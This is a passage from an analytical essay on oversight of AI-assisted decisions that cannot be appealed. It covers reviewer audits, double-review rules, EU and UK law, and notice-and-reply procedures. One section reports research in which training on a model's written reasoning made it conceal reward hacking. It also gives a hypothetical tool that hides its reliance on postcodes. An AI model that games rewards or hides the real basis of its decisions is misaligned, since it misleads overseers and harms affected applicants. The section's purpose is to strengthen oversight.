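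A minimum review time would prevent denials in 1.2 seconds, but there is little evidence that it makes people more careful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, whether or not they were under time pressure, though the pressure seemed to make their errors larger. The minimum should at least reflect how long a careful reading takes. Trained research assistants needed 14 minutes for each of the Los Angeles files, which average 55 pages. Giving court staff ten more minutes for each of 30,000 requests a year would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three more full-time employees. A reviewer can still leave a file open and do something else, so the operator has to measure the results as well.

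The most direct way to do that is to plant errors in the reviewers' queue, as with the auditors, and stop each one before it affects anybody. If the reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 72%. Planting one error for every 50 real files adds about 2% to the work, and may keep reviewers alert when the tool is usually right. The planted errors should include omissions as well as invented details. Independent experts should also check a sample of the outputs that reviewers changed, to find out how many were correct before the change.

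Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the tool without harming their careers. ProPublica reports that Cigna gave more than 70 of its doctors a monthly dashboard comparing how many cases each had handled, and former medical directors took this to mean that the company valued speed. Cigna says its doctors are not allowed to "rubber stamp" denials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that productivity targets not harm the careers of reviewers who override a tool. An operator can also require a short written reason for both agreeing and disagreeing, so that both take equal effort. This takes a few minutes per case.

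The Wisconsin experiment shows that giving reviewers the authority to override a tool won't by itself make their overrides correct. A quota for disagreement would be a mistake, because a reviewer can meet it without catching many errors. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of its errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs will change about 4% of cases. A reviewer who changes 4% of cases at random will have the same override rate but catch only about 4% of the errors.

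### When the reviewer is wrong

Most oversight rules let the human's decision stand when human and machine disagree. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton objects that the human may be wrong. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI tool are each 90% accurate at identifying cancerous moles but make different mistakes. The firm suggests taking a biopsy whenever either flags a mole as possibly cancerous, because an unnecessary biopsy does much less harm than a missed cancer. It also describes a system for reading mammograms in which a radiologist who sees nothing wrong must look again, or ask a colleague to, if the machine flagged cancer with high confidence.

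Where a wrongful denial is the worse mistake, a claim should be denied only if the reviewer and the tool would both deny it. Either could then prevent a wrongful denial by the other. If the tool would approve a claim that the reviewer wants to deny, someone else should decide.

Adding a second reviewer raises a similar question about whose decision stands when the reviewers disagree. The table assumes that 50 of 1,000 proposed denials are wrong, and that each reviewer catches 60% of the wrongful denials and mistakenly overturns 1% of the correct ones.

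| Rule | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful grants created | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | About 10 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, and either can block a denial | 8 | 19 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, and both must object to block it | 32 | Fewer than 1 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, and a third settles disagreements | 18 | Fewer than 1 | About 2,040 |

Letting either reviewer block a denial does the least harm when a wrongful denial is more than about twice as bad as a wrongful grant, as it is in asylum cases. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as in a dispute between two building firms, using a third reviewer is better. In arbitration, the second and third opinions could only be advisory, because the arbitrator has to decide personally. Requiring both reviewers to object before a denial is blocked costs twice as much as using one reviewer and leaves more people wrongly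 denied.

These figures hold only if the reviewers miss different things. Two people who read the same defective summary will probably overlook the same missing fact, and the second review will then add expense but catch few additional errors. The second reviewer should therefore start from the full file without knowing what the first one concluded. Operators can limit the cost by using a second reviewer only for proposed denials that nobody can appeal.

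### The law on human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

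Green points out that the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR gives operators an incentive to add a token reviewer. This is especially harmful when there is no appeal. If a reviewer's signature takes the decision outside Article 22, the person also loses the right to contest it, which may have been their only chance to get it corrected.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's assessment of her. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling concerned a score, so it leaves open whether the same applies to an AI summary.

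The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and 1.2 seconds of review would be hard to describe as meaningful. But the Act also gives organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions completely, provided they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as someone's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Many asylum decisions use such data.

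Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this oversight covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. A reviewer may therefore have to reject an output that meets the provider's own accuracy or fairness measures. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as asylum and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

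None of these laws expressly requires stronger review when a decision can't be appealed. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest, because oversight must be "commensurate with the risks" and the context of use, and a regulator could reasonably count the lack of an appeal as part of that context. The Act also requires the European Commission to consider how easily an outcome can be reversed, but only when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and asylum. Legislators could require the same for denials that nobody can appeal. Until they do, whoever buys or regulates the system can require reviewers to catch at least as large a share of errors as an appeal would have corrected, and require the operator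 to prove that they do by planting errors in the cases they review.

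## Giving reasons and a chance to reply before the decision is final

A reviewer can compare the AI's output with the file, but often only the affected person knows that the file itself is wrong. Kémy Adé, for example, knew without any training that she had never wired a control panel.

### Why reasons matter without an appeal

Lawyers usually defend the duty to give reasons on the ground that people need reasons in order to appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a ruling discussed below, states that an explanation must enable a person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". If nobody can hear the challenge, the duty seems to lose its main purpose, and an operator could argue that writing a detailed refusal letter is wasted effort.

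The operator would be partly right, because reasons sent after a final decision correct very few mistakes. A woman who learns from a final letter that the agency misread her payslip has nobody to send the payslip to. The reasons can still support a judicial review or help an auditor notice a repeated fault. An official who has to write them may also discover that they don't hold up, as Justice Sheehan pointed out in the Quebec arbitration case.

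An operator owes someone who cannot appeal at least as much explanation as someone who can, and owes it sooner. That person needs to see the AI's summary, the evidence and the provisional reasons while the decision-maker can still change the result. The American Arbitration Association lets parties correct its AI tool's summaries, but the Home Office doesn't tell asylum claimants that it has made an AI summary.

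The correction formula can estimate how well a chance to reply would replace an appeal. If a share *r* of wrongly refused people reply, and the decision-maker corrects a share *q* of their cases, the remaining error is *e*(1 − *rq*). Replying to a letter is easier than appealing, so *r* may be higher than the share who would have appealed. But *q* may be lower than a tribunal's correction rate, because the reply goes to an organisation that has already drafted a refusal. In the benefits agency example, appeals corrected 30 of 100 wrongful denials. If 60 of those 100 people reply, the agency might correct 40 of their cases, which is more than appeals corrected, or only 15, which is half as many.

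The agency sent George Eldridge, whose disability benefits were at issue in *Mathews*, its tentative reasons for ending them. He wrote back disputing one description of his condition, and the agency ended his benefits anyway. Whether or not that decision was right, someone who did not draft the refusal should consider the reply.

### Four things called an explanation

Suppose a bakery worker who earns $1,100 a month applies for a benefit limited to people with monthly incomes of up to $1,500. In May her sister lent her $900 for car repairs. An AI tool processes her bank statement, counts the loan as wages, calculates her income as $2,000 and drafts a refusal. The agency could explain the refusal in four ways.

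| Kind of explanation | What the agency could tell her | What she could spot |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works in general | Software reads bank statements, adds up income and compares it with the limit | Nothing about her own case |
| Which facts drove the outcome | Wages of $1,100 and earnings of $900 received on 14 May | The $900 was a loan |
| What would have changed the outcome | An income of $1,500 or less | The refusal is wrong, because she earns $1,100, but not why |
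| The legal reasons | The rules exclude anyone with a monthly income above $1,500 | Very little, unless she also learns what the agency counted as income |

The facts are the most useful explanation here, but they would not expose every mistake. If the tool had correctly identified the loan but the agency wrongly believed that loans count as income, every listed fact would be true, and she or an adviser could find the mistake only from the legal reasons.

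A tool can also apply a narrower test than the law does. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports recommendations from a workshop of US officials, technologists and lawyers, gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". The claimant must be able to prove necessity using factors that are not in the software.

None of the four explanations would reveal an omission. If she had sent a signed loan agreement and the tool had missed it, the agency could give all four without mentioning the agreement. The notice should therefore also list every document the agency received and include the AI's summary in full.

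### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments usually test people who use AI advice to answer a question. In several recent ones, explanations made the advice more persuasive but didn't help people notice when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% of people rightly overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations improved results overall, but they didn't help people catch wrong advice, which is what matters most when a wrongful denial is final.

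*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had participants choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. Among people with no experience of AI who got a text explanation, 76.7% of those who had been wrong switched when the AI was right, but 73.3% also switched when the AI was wrong. People with experience of AI distinguished more between right and wrong suggestions, with switching rates of 51.1% and 36.9%.

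One possible reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that found this. Participants also coped best with the AI's wrong predictions under the conditions they trusted least. An agency that asks claimants whether its letter was clear and reassuring would therefore learn very little about whether they could find a mistake in it.

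Explanations tied to specific evidence seem to work better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found in a question-answering experiment that explanations pointing to evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to agree with it, but some participants said they compared its verdict with the evidence and trusted it less when the two conflicted. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which highlighting the relevant text helped people judge an AI's answer, though misleading visual cues often persuaded them more than errors in the text did. The dermatology experiment in the previous section also suggests that a source can make a wrong answer more convincing.

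These participants had to work out the truth from the material they were given, whereas the bakery worker already knows that the $900 was a loan. She should be much better at catching errors about her own life, but she also has an incentive to dispute a correct refusal. An operator can test this before launch by giving volunteers notices about their own records, planting mistakes in some, and counting how many mistakes they find and how many correct facts they dispute.

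### When the written reasons leave out the real cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can omit what drove the answer, but an official could easily take it for a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that Google analysed to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The analysis looked at "reward hacking", which means getting a high score through a shortcut the developers did not intend. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's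 reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before.

This was one small run, but an agency could easily cause the same problem. Suppose it finds that a tool sometimes refuses claims because of the applicant's postcode, and trains the tool by marking down every draft that mentions a postcode. The tool may learn to stop mentioning postcodes but still use them. At Google's rates, the drafts would disclose the postcode in 89 of 100 such refusals before training and 64 afterwards.

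An operator should therefore give explanations that people can check. Anyone can check a listed fact by opening the bank statement. The operator can check whether the tool would have approved the claim without the $900 by removing that amount and running the tool again several times. A lawyer can check whether the rule exists and whether the facts meet it, although this won't show whether the rule led the tool to refuse. Checking a general description of the system requires testing many cases, because one person's file isn't enough. Nobody can use the file to check the model's own account of its reasoning either, because the file doesn't record what happened inside the model.

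If an applicant does earn more than the limit, how the tool reached that conclusion may not matter. It matters much more where the rules leave room for judgement, because a tool could refuse applicants from one group for a valid reason that it overlooks in another. Individual notices will rarely reveal this, so the operator still needs the separate audits for each group.

### What the law requires, and when

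| Law | What the person can get | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | How an automated decision used their data | On request, but there is no outcome to explain until the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to seek redress | By the time the restriction starts |
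| US due process | Notice of a government decision and a chance to object | Before or after, depending on the balance in *Mathews* |

The Court of Justice interpreted this GDPR right in February 2025, in a case about a woman in Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that the explanation must concern the individual case, not just how the system works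 in general.

The ruling also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain the result it actually produced if that differed from the one it disclosed to the woman. This protection is useful but slow. The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2022 and waited three years for the answers.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The right arises only once the decision "is taken", so it can't help anyone prevent a mistake. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some rules to December 2027, including those that classify uses such as asylum and public benefits as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.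 It is therefore doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. Under the same regulation, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The same regulation gives AI companies more procedural protection than it gives the people their systems assess. Before the EU's AI Office finds that a company has broken the Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can also see the Office's file, within limits. A benefit claimant would need similar protections.

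Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give banned users a specific statement of reasons, including the facts relied on and whether the platform used automation. The statement must be precise enough for the user to seek redress, but the platform can send it with the ban. The Oversight Board's principle that users should be able to explain their side applies to the appeal, not the original decision.

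US law comes closest to requiring a chance to reply before a decision, though it binds only the government. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the Supreme Court held that people must get notice and a chance to object in "any proceeding which is to be accorded finality". The Court used "finality" to mean that a judgment is binding, not that it cannot be appealed, but its reasoning applies in both senses. In *Mathews*, the Court allowed the government to postpone a full hearing partly because the disabled worker had already received the proposed reasons and a summary of the evidence, and could see the file and reply in writing. According to Lawfare, notices about automated decisions must also be understandable and give people information they can act on.

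### Delay and gaming

Waiting for replies can be expensive when an agency wants to stop payments it is already making. Suppose it proposes to end 1,000 people's benefits of $150 a week, and 900 of them no longer qualify. A three-week procedure pays those 900 people an extra $405,000. If it prevents 40 wrongful cut-offs, preventing each one costs about $10,000, which is what a person would lose in 67 weeks without the benefit. The delay is worth paying for if a wrongful cut-off would last much longer than a year, as it easily could with no appeal. It is less clearly worth paying for if the person could reapply. New claims don't carry this cost, because the agency pays nothing until it decides.

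Fraud investigators worry instead that someone who learns the agency has found one hidden bank account will also learn that it has missed the other. But the agency can disclose the facts it relies on without revealing how it found them or what else it searched for. It should be more careful about telling people what would have changed a fraud score than about explaining an income limit, because the limit is already public, while details of the score would show people how to avoid detection. It is better to use a fraud score to select cases for investigation, and then base any denial on evidence that the person can answer.

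Sometimes the decisive evidence is secret, such as a tip from an informant. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets offers a model. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. An operator that cannot show the decisive evidence to either the affected person or an independent reviewer should not make the decision final.

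### A notice-and-reply procedure

The operator should send a notice only when it proposes a denial, so that approvals go out immediately. The notice should list each fact the proposed denial relies on and where it appears in the file, the documents received, the AI's summary, the legal rule and what would change the outcome. The person can then mark any item as wrong, add what is missing and attach evidence, by phone or on paper if they prefer. Tying replies to listed items keeps them short, which helps now that anyone can use AI to write long objections.

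Someone who did not prepare the denial should read the full file, consider the reply and answer each disputed point in writing. Until then, the operator should leave the affected person's position unchanged or take only steps it can reverse.

| Setting | What happens during the reply period | Reasonable time to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | The arbitrator does not sign the award | 5 business days |
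| Asylum | The claimant stays in the country | 14 days, or longer to get a medical report |
| Account ban | The platform suspends the account and keeps the data | 14 days |
| Benefit claim | Existing payments continue | 14 days |
| Care after hospital | The insurer keeps paying for the bed | 2 days |

In arbitration, this means showing both sides the draft award. The losing party will want to argue the whole case again, so the rules should limit comments to factual mistakes, overlooked exhibits and legal authorities that are false or misread. The parties in Quebec could then have found the invented decisions before the arbitrator signed. In England, though, a party that fails to check the draft might lose the right to complain later. In asylum cases, the Home Office could send claimants the AI summary with the interview record, which they can already correct. It should also send them provisional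 reasons before it certifies a claim and removes the appeal.

An operator must not treat a person's silence as evidence, which Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS system both did. If the person doesn't reply, the operator should try a second way of reaching them. If there is still no reply, it should decide on the evidence it already had.

The staff time is modest. Suppose the benefits agency proposes 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong, and staff need 10 minutes to check each notice. If 300 people reply and each reply takes 45 minutes, staff spend about 390 hours in total, or 24 minutes per proposed denial. If this corrects 40 of the wrongful denials, each correction takes just under 10 hours of work. That leaves 60 people wrongly denied, which meets the agency's limit of 70 but not the stricter limit of 48. If reviewers first caught 60 of the 100 mistakes, and replies then corrected the same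 40% of the rest, 24 would remain. Replies might correct a larger share, because the mistakes reviewers miss will include some, like the sister's loan, that nobody could have found in the file.
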